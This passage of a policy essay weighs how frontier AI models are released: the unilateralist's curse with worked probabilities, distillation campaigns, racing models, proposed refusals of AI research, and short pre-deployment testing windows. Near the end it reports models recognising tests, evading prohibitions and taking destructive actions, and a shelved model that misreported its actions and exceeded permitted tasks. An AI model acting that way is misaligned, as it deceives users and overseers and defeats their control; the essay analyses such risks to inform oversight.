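On the invented figures above, 200 partners with hosted access would cause one serious case of misuse every 40 years. Sharing the model would reduce the overall risk if the partners' repairs prevented more than one equally serious attack in that time. This seems likely for companies whose software hundreds of millions of people rely on, provided they fix the flaws they find. It is less clear for a partner that maintains little important code, or that produces more reports than anyone can handle, since its accounts are just as easy to steal.

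Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced security tools. If 0.5% of partners were breached each year, 100,000 partners would suffer about 500 breaches annually, and many small organisations have weaker security than Microsoft or Google. Vetting could not be the main protection at that scale. The developer would need safeguards that still work when an unauthorised person has logged in.

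## The unilateralist's curse and the number of actors with access

Vetting can keep out people who want to do harm, but well-meaning people can also do harm if they misjudge the consequences. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will make a serious misjudgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

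In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects everybody. They also give a real case from nineteenth-century Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did it and said in 1859 that a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

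### The model

Suppose N actors could each take a certain action, such as publishing a model's weights, and all of them care only about the common good. The action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each actor estimates it with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that a particular actor goes ahead with a harmful action is

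p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This has the same form as the formula for breaches, but p is now the chance of an honest misjudgement.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only after overestimating the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The formula also gives the chances for other values:

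| True value of the action | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (very harmful) | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| −1 (harmful) | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| +1 (beneficial) | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |

No actor in the model is reckless or biased, but one who is too optimistic about a harmful action decides for everybody. Another actor's excessive pessimism doesn't offset this error, because that actor just does nothing. More actors help when the action is beneficial, because a single actor would miss the opportunity 16% of the time and five would almost never all miss it.

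The size of the actors' errors matters as much as the number of actors. Halving the errors would cut the chance that at least one of five actors takes the harmful action from 58% to 11%. Better testing of a model therefore also weakens the curse, by making those errors smaller.

For AI releases, the errors are probably large. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four ways of releasing a model, from hosted access to weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. In the baseline case, a well-resourced attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a withheld model, and an ordinary defender takes 1.43 years. After a year, 39% of these attackers would still lack one, compared with 50% of the defenders. Publishing the weights would therefore help defenders somewhat more than sophisticated attackers, but it would help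 petty criminals most, because they have hardly any other way to get such a model. Two people could disagree about publication in good faith if one thought mainly of the defenders and the other mainly of the criminals. Commey assumed these rates rather than measured them, so we can't use the calculation to decide which of the two is right.

### Remedies and their limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the curse.

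Actors can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of going ahead with the harmful action would fall from 58% to about 1%. But actors may not know who else can act, and sharing the information may itself cause the harm. Well-informed people also often still disagree.

An actor who cannot talk to the others can still allow for what they may know. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everybody else holds back, and if they all do, they have probably seen something to worry about. The actor should therefore require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. If the true values of possible actions are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people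 can often apply this, since it takes careful reasoning about probabilities and an idea of how many others could act.

The forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what perfectly rational people would do. They can't all follow their own impressions, but they can't all ignore them either, because then nobody could learn anything from the others' silence. One solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. Suppose 15 scientists each consider publishing the same paper, and their impressions of whether it would do good are right 75% of the time. Each one who likes the idea should then publish with a probability of about 15%. The essay's formulas imply that somebody would publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all the scientists followed their impressions. A beneficial paper would go unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote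 would lead to either mistake less than 2% of the time.

The remaining remedy is to let the group decide by vote, even if some members still disagree. In the example with five actors, a majority would approve the harmful action only about 3% of the time, while a single actor with sole authority would take it 16% of the time. Sole authority also removes the curse, but voting works much better because the others can outvote one actor's mistake. A model's developer could apply this by keeping control of the weights while letting several independent outsiders vote on whether to publish them.

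Deciding who should vote is hard. People who can take an action may have acquired the means because they already favoured it, so a vote among them could be skewed towards going ahead. Millions of others may be affected, but they may lack the relevant information, and the group able to act may be unable to share it safely.

Laws and existing institutions can sometimes solve the problem, but a national law leaves the same problem among countries, since the country most favourable to the action will probably allow it. An American ban on publishing powerful weights would not bind a Chinese company. Scientists have sometimes agreed on limits without a law. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the Asilomar conference adopted guidelines in February 1975. AI companies would probably find such an agreement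 harder to keep because they have much more money at stake.

### Is acting alone usually bad?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them, citing Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis among others. The essay argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone. It recommends that critics point to the specific harm an action might do rather than appeal to a general rule of deference.

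In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the model but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three.

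This is a good way to decide when to worry about an AI release. A hosted model is a little like the drug, because its developer can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer do either.

### Weights, hosted access and independent copies

If Anthropic gives 200 partners copies of a model instead of hosted access, every partner can publish the weights, which otherwise only Anthropic could do. Suppose publication would be so harmful that each partner has only about a 1 in 740 chance of honestly thinking it a good idea (a true value of −3). There is still a 24% chance that at least one of the 200 thinks so. Contracts and the threat of a lawsuit would stop some of these partners, but perhaps not one who sincerely believed that the public needed the model.

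Once the weights are public, the developer can offer a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee anyone will adopt it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that because releasing weights is permanent, developers should weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each release and not commit to openness in advance. The curse is milder with hosted access because the developer can withdraw it. The main harms are then the effort of undoing the release and any damage done before someone notices.

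Hosted access still lets partners take smaller irreversible steps. If several of them find the same software flaw and its maker is slow to fix it, any of them could decide that users deserve a public warning. The most impatient partner would then determine when the flaw becomes public.

The number of actors also includes developers who never got access but can build an equivalent model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 finding that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A company that guards its own weights therefore can't stop a more optimistic developer from publishing a comparable model, and its caution matters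 most while no other developer has one.

Something similar happened with GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. A student at the Technical University of Munich tried to train a copy and announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* a plan to release it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the episode, says the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus free computing from Google. The student read every response and spent an hour talking with OpenAI staff, but decided to withhold the copy only after a later conversation with a safety researcher, who argued that people needed to establish norms before someone built a truly dangerous model. The student still disagreed with OpenAI about much of the case.

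This is how deference is supposed to work, but the student gave up little, because the copy seems to have been weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. Hugging Face also decided against releasing the large model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019). But a group at Brown University trained its own version and published the weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. One group's judgement was enough to override the caution of the rest. GPT-2 was a weak model by today's standards, so the Brown group may well have been right that publishing its version was worthwhile. The episode is better evidence that the most optimistic actor determines the outcome than that harm results.

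### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculations so far assume that the actors' errors are independent. But AI companies hire each other's former staff, read the same papers and often use the same tests. If a test underestimates how much a model knows about viruses, all of them may be too optimistic at once.

Suppose half the variance in each actor's error comes from a source they all share. In the example with a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%, and for ten actors from 82% to 54%. If they shared all their errors, the chance would be 16% for any number of actors, because they would all make the same decision.

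Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also weaken the best remedy for it. With half the variance shared, a majority of five would wrongly approve the harmful action about 11% of the time, up from 3% when errors are independent, which is not much better than letting one actor decide. Five evaluators who all rely on a developer's own test results would add little to the developer's judgement, while two who ran different tests might add a lot. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* recommends that actors form their judgements independently but act jointly.

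### When one actor can block a good action

Bostrom and colleagues describe a reverse form of the curse, in which any one actor can block an action that needs everyone's cooperation. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the others think beneficial.

The same arithmetic applies when any one body can block a release. Suppose a release has a true value of +1 and needs the approval of five independent bodies, such as the developer's board, two government agencies, a security firm and an outside evaluator. If each wrongly refuses 16% of the time, the chance that at least one blocks the release is 58%. But if each would also wrongly approve a release with a true value of −1 16% of the time, the chance that all five would approve it is only about one in 10,000.

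Such strict approval makes more sense for publishing weights than for hosted access. The five bodies can reconsider a refusal later, but they can't take back published weights. If a hosted model would help hospitals repair their software, an unnecessary delay may do more harm than a release the developer could quickly reverse.

A voluntary slowdown may require every leading developer to take part, so one company that underestimates its benefits can make it fail, just as one party can block a release that needs unanimous approval. This is a reason to put a waiting period into law, as Amodei proposes.

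### Honest error, malice and the single holder

Checking people's intentions doesn't address the unilateralist's curse, which arises even when everyone has good intentions, and deliberation and voting won't stop a thief. A company that shares an AI model with more partners has to deal with both problems.

Real developers also have commercial interests, which may make them too optimistic about releasing a model. If a company's estimates are on average half a standard deviation too high, its chance of taking the harmful action in the example rises from 16% to 31%. Reducing the number of actors to one does not correct this bias, which is a separate problem from the curse.

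If there is only one holder, nobody else can make the decision, so the curse disappears. But the outside check disappears too, because nobody else has a comparable model for testing the holder's claims or resisting abuse. The curse is therefore a good argument against giving many people the ability to publish dangerous weights, but a poor one against letting more people use or inspect a model under supervision.

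In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) saw a related danger in their own remedy, because deference helps groups cooperate even when they are already too powerful. If each boss in a criminal cartel can break it up by leaving, everyone else is better off when the bosses don't defer to one another. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed publishing them, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. The result might have been different if he had counted the public's likely votes.

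An AI employee who discovers that executives are misusing a secret model is in a similar position. If the employee consults only colleagues with the same access, the people the misuse would harm have no say. Telling the public that the model exists is also much less dangerous than releasing the model, so the employee has less reason to defer to the majority.

### One project or several

People disagree about whether Western countries should have a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The curse is an argument for a single project, because each extra project is another group that could wrongly decide a dangerous system is safe. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) focuses on arguments about racing, security and concentrated power.

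A single project would have no Western competitor, so it could spend more time on safety. It might also be easier to protect from theft, since fewer security systems could fail and the government would probably help more. The effects on the race with China are less clear. Combining the West's computing power might give the United States a larger lead and more time to slow down later. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might respond by centralising its own work or trying harder to steal the weights.

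The main argument for having several projects is that it helps prevent concentrated power. Rival companies have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell good models cheaply to keep their customers. A single project could withhold its best models without losing business, and it would probably be closer to the US government. Rules could require it to share access, but a powerful project might later ignore them. Competition can also improve safety if companies examine each other's models or customers prefer safer ones.

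Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse than several, because it would concentrate power, and says that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. It says it could be wrong if governments can't secure several projects or regulate the race between them, or if China speeds up less than expected. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a resulting catastrophe below 10%, and someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

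Some supporters of a single project say it is inevitable because training costs keep rising and governments will want control. Forethought replies that two projects could both be profitable if revenue were more than double the cost of training. Governments can also get involved without merging companies, as the United States did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The risk from the curse depends less on how many projects exist than on how many can take a dangerous step without anyone else's agreement. Forethought suggests that several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Alternatively, one project could do the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Both designs would preserve some competition while limiting unilateral action, though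 whoever ran the central body would have considerable power.

Forethought also considers forcing a leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one (a measure that also counts better algorithms). This would limit the leader's advantage, but any buyer could publish the weights. Forethought's other suggestion, cheap hosted access to models near the frontier, would avoid that risk but let the leader cut off its rivals.

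## Whether wider access speeds up competitors

A rival company can gain a lot from hosted access, which lets customers send a model questions but not publish its weights. The rival can train its own model on the answers, try to match an ability it now knows is possible, or use the model to help with its research. Sales also pay for the next model, but that money goes mainly to the company that released the current one.

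### Training on a rival's answers

AI companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller and cheaper ones on a larger one's answers. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which helps teach another model to reason. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and could then use the grades as rewards in training.

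*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the US think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic attributed a later, larger campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy customer might easily send, although the total was about 640,000 a day. Anthropic therefore looks for the same narrow request arriving from hundreds of accounts at once. Closing the accounts doesn't end the practice, because foreign developers also buy logs of legitimate users' conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

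These are Anthropic's own counts, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and significantly shortened their development times. They also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. China called the accusations unfounded, and Moonshot has denied distilling, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. Some details in the advisory are also imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months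 after R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions.

How much distillation helps is less clear. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything the original can do. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

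Test scores can't settle this, but they make the official's view look too simple. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP estimates that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on this index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. By November 2025 the lead had grown to about 9 points, although the alleged campaigns were well under way. In mid-2026, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The American frontier had risen about 21 points in the previous 17 months, so the five-point gap was roughly four months of progress at that rate.

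Distillation depends on access. Anthropic said the campaigns it found between February and September targeted its generally available models, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. A rival cannot query a model that stays inside the company unless it steals the model or gets access through a partner. Each wider release therefore gives copiers a better model to learn from, but someone else still has to build that model first. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used distillation themselves, warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation is more likely to narrow a follower's gap with the leader than to put the follower ahead.

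Better protection reduces the problem without removing it. If the 90% to 99% cut that Anthropic claims for Fable 5.2 had applied to the Alibaba campaign, between 288,000 and 2.9 million exchanges would have got through. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A company trying to match a frontier model probably needs far more, but the exchanges that got through could still teach a model particular skills.

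Much of the American industry defends distillation. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, describes it as a widely used way to improve and test models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories oppose sweeping restrictions, but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and want targeted legal and commercial remedies for such efforts.

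Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, though it also considers the technique legitimate. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kinds of distillation are acceptable, and the letter does not settle whether using fake accounts to break a company's terms of use is unlawful. OpenAI signed late, although its terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models. In November it reported more attempts to distil its models, according to CNA.

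### Knowing that something is possible

A company that knows a rival has succeeded can spend more on the same goal with less fear of wasting the money. Investors learn from the success too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that the chip factories, digital text and networks that AI needed already existed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but a product that anyone could try made it much easier to raise money.

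More recent cases are hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack within about two months of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI can hardly have planned, trained and tested the model in that time, so most of the work must have begun earlier.

The Mythos case also shows that rivals can learn what is possible without access. Anthropic published the model's scores but withheld the model. Access would have helped competitors check the claims and study how the model worked through a problem, but the most important information was what the model could do, and they already had that from the announcement.

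### Using a rival's model for research

Rivals can also use a released model to develop their own AI. The US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve its internal software. The company also gave the tool misleading instructions to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product.

Such help can be valuable. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, and that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut the cost of running its models by 20%. But a rival gains only the leader's advantage over the best model it could otherwise use, which may be its own. Moonshot, for instance, had its own Kimi K3 design a chip. If a company works 1.5 times as fast with its own model as with none, and would work 1.8 times as fast with the leader's, access to the leader's model makes it 20% faster, or less if its researchers spend much of their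 time waiting for chips. MiniMax's case is good evidence that rivals use released models in this way, but it doesn't show how much time they save.

### Revenue

A frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much, and describes three of them as having spent it without success. Sales help a company pay for its next model, so releasing a model speeds up the company's own development.

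Releasing the leading developer's best model often slows its competitors, because it draws away some customers who would otherwise have helped fund their research. This can hold even if the competitors' engineers learn something from the model. Across the industry, however, better products attract more customers and investors, and much of that money pays for faster development.

### A model of the race

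Faster rivals are most dangerous if they make everyone less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe how that could happen with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

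score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions do not affect the outcome, because those teams did not build the AI.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

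Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

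s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own capabilities, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, meaning that the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

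| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages show the main results, but they are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of μ and e. More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information usually make disaster more likely. Information adds risk because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

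There are exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. When μ and e are both low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

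### How well it fits hosted release

One of this model's results bears on access, even though nobody in the model shares anything. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If distillation and research help cut its lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70%. Anyone who accepts the model therefore has good reason to worry about access that helps rivals catch up. But the same reasoning favours a large lead for one company, which also gives its insiders unchecked power.

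Several of the model's assumptions fit hosted release poorly. It describes a single contest in which each team chooses its level of safety once. Real companies release one AI system after another, can see how their rivals respond, and can change course. Hosted access also adds few teams, because it brings in customers, very few of whom could afford to become frontier developers.

Wider access could increase or reduce enmity between competitors. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust between teams. Covert copying, however, has eroded trust. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over it, and China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations of copying to contain Chinese developers.

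Another assumption in the model is that safety always slows development. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum post about the paper, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI effective. This is plausible for basic reliability, since customers won't keep paying for a model that deletes their files, but less plausible for protection against rare disasters, because customers may never notice whether a model has it.

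Finally, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every company. This assumption is reasonable if an AI escapes human control, but not if a hosted model helps someone commit a crime, because the victims and the developer suffer while rivals may gain customers.

### How release could slow the race

Patel expects his 90-day rule to reduce racing, partly because preparing a release takes effort away from the leader's research. For instance, a company has to train its model to make presentations and animated videos, skills its own researchers hardly need.

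Serving customers also takes chips. If Anthropic already keeps over 70% of its computing power for its own work, as the leaked investor letter estimates, dropping its customers would increase the computing power available for that work by at most 43%. That would be a large gain for a few months, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for more chips. Release therefore slows a developer more over a few months than over several years.

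Releases might also reassure companies that overestimate their competitors. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know how capabilities are distributed, so they never systematically overestimate each other, but real companies might. A leader with e = 1 that is 0.8 ahead but fears its lead is only 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.2, when its best choice would have been 0.8. Seeing the rival's model would help correct this mistake, provided the rival isn't hiding a better one.

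*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model that focuses more on what companies can see. Two firms profit from being ahead, but each advance of the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. At some point, the risk outweighs the profit from continuing, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

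Having more information about each other does not always help firms. When they only partly trust each other to behave rationally, getting news sooner can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is very low, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

Product launches are also poor evidence of whether a company has stopped developing new models. A company that releases nothing for six months may have stopped, or it may be working in secret. Under Patel's rule, a long gap between releases would be slightly better evidence of stopping, because the company could not be using an unreleased model to build the next one. It could still be training a new model with the help of an older one, though.

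*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the winner gains so much that the players race for fear of coming second, however large the shared catastrophe would be. A company that believed this about AI would not slow down after learning that a rival was close. Whether companies race less when they can see each other's capabilities therefore depends partly on how much they think they would lose by finishing second.

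Under voluntary release, a company that shared its best models would be at a disadvantage to rivals that kept theirs to themselves. An industry-wide rule avoids this problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined in. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A law that delayed the leader and its followers alike would restrict them less than a pause.

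But an American law would not bind Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If MiniMax did so again under Patel's rule, it would have almost three months to use the model before Anthropic could use it to build a successor. Patel's wording also lets American rivals use the model for their own research from the first day, since they would not be building *its* successor.

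### If released models refuse AI research

Patel would let released models refuse to do frontier AI research, which would make it harder for rivals to use them for it. Refusals would do much less to prevent distillation, because the requests can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times.

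A determined rival could also divide its research into harmless-looking programming tasks. Honest outsiders would be less likely to do that, so refusals could hurt them more. A safety researcher testing whether a model can hide its goals must write training code, run experiments and build tests, and so must a hospital training a small model to read scans. Someone trying to make a model more capable does the same kinds of work. The refusals could apply only to frontier work, but a filter often cannot distinguish code that will run on eight chips from code that will run on 80,000.

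How much the refusals reduced researchers' output would depend on what they got instead. If an older model answered the blocked requests, as already happens with some requests to Fable 5.2, outsiders would still have help from a model one generation behind. Suppose the new model makes a researcher three times as productive and the old one twice as productive. Outsiders would then lose a third of their output. If progress became as fast as the AI Futures Project forecasts for early 2029, outsiders whose model was three months behind the best would lose almost 90% of their output.

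Some defences against distillation could harm outside research less visibly. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. An evaluator who sends thousands of similar questions can look like a distiller. The evaluator would notice if the model refused to answer, but might never notice altered answers and could publish false results.

Developers could exempt approved researchers, which would remove much of the drawback for those on the list. Everyone else would still be unable to use the model for AI research, the ability that matters most to a company's lead because it helps the company build a better model. Even after Patel's 90 days, the developer could use the model for AI research and the public could not.

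## What early release does to the time for testing

A company legally required to release a model by a fixed date can run only the tests it can finish by then. If testers find a serious fault in the last week, the company has to release the model anyway or break the rule. Companies already set launch dates for commercial reasons, and outside testers complain that these dates leave them too little time. A legal deadline could leave them even less.

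### What testers have to check

Testers try to find out what a model can do, especially in areas where its help could lead to catastrophe. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive people and undermine their oversight.

Testers also try to break through a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). OpenAI gave at least one outside group a version without refusal training, which helps because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have fulfilled the request. Testing safeguards takes time because the developer has to repair each weakness and let the testers try again.

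Alignment is whether a model behaves as its developer intends, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether GPT-6.2 gets around explicit prohibitions, hides obstacles from users, takes destructive actions or obeys unauthorised requests from other AI agents. These tests are the hardest to rush, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Newer models notice inconsistencies that older ones missed, so testers must keep making their scenarios more realistic.

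### How long testers get

Developers often don't publish how long outsiders had to test a model. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them from developers' and testers' reports with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
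| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
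| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for these models describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. None of the evaluations in the table lasted that long.

Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

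TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight OpenAI employees and outside testers complained of having "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. They had spent six months on GPT-4 and had found some of its worrying capabilities only after two. Testers now have better tools and know more about what to look for, so they may not need two months to find the same things, but a week is very little time to find a danger nobody has seen before.

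By July 2026, some testers still had only days to test a model, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, which ruled out large evaluations. Money is also an obstacle. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Delaying a model's release would not raise the usage cap or help testers afford those flaws.

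Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill can't easily insist on another month of testing. More time also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. The major developers already use outside testers, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the tests can constrain them.

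### GPT-6.1 Astra

In at least one case, a company's own tests stopped a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

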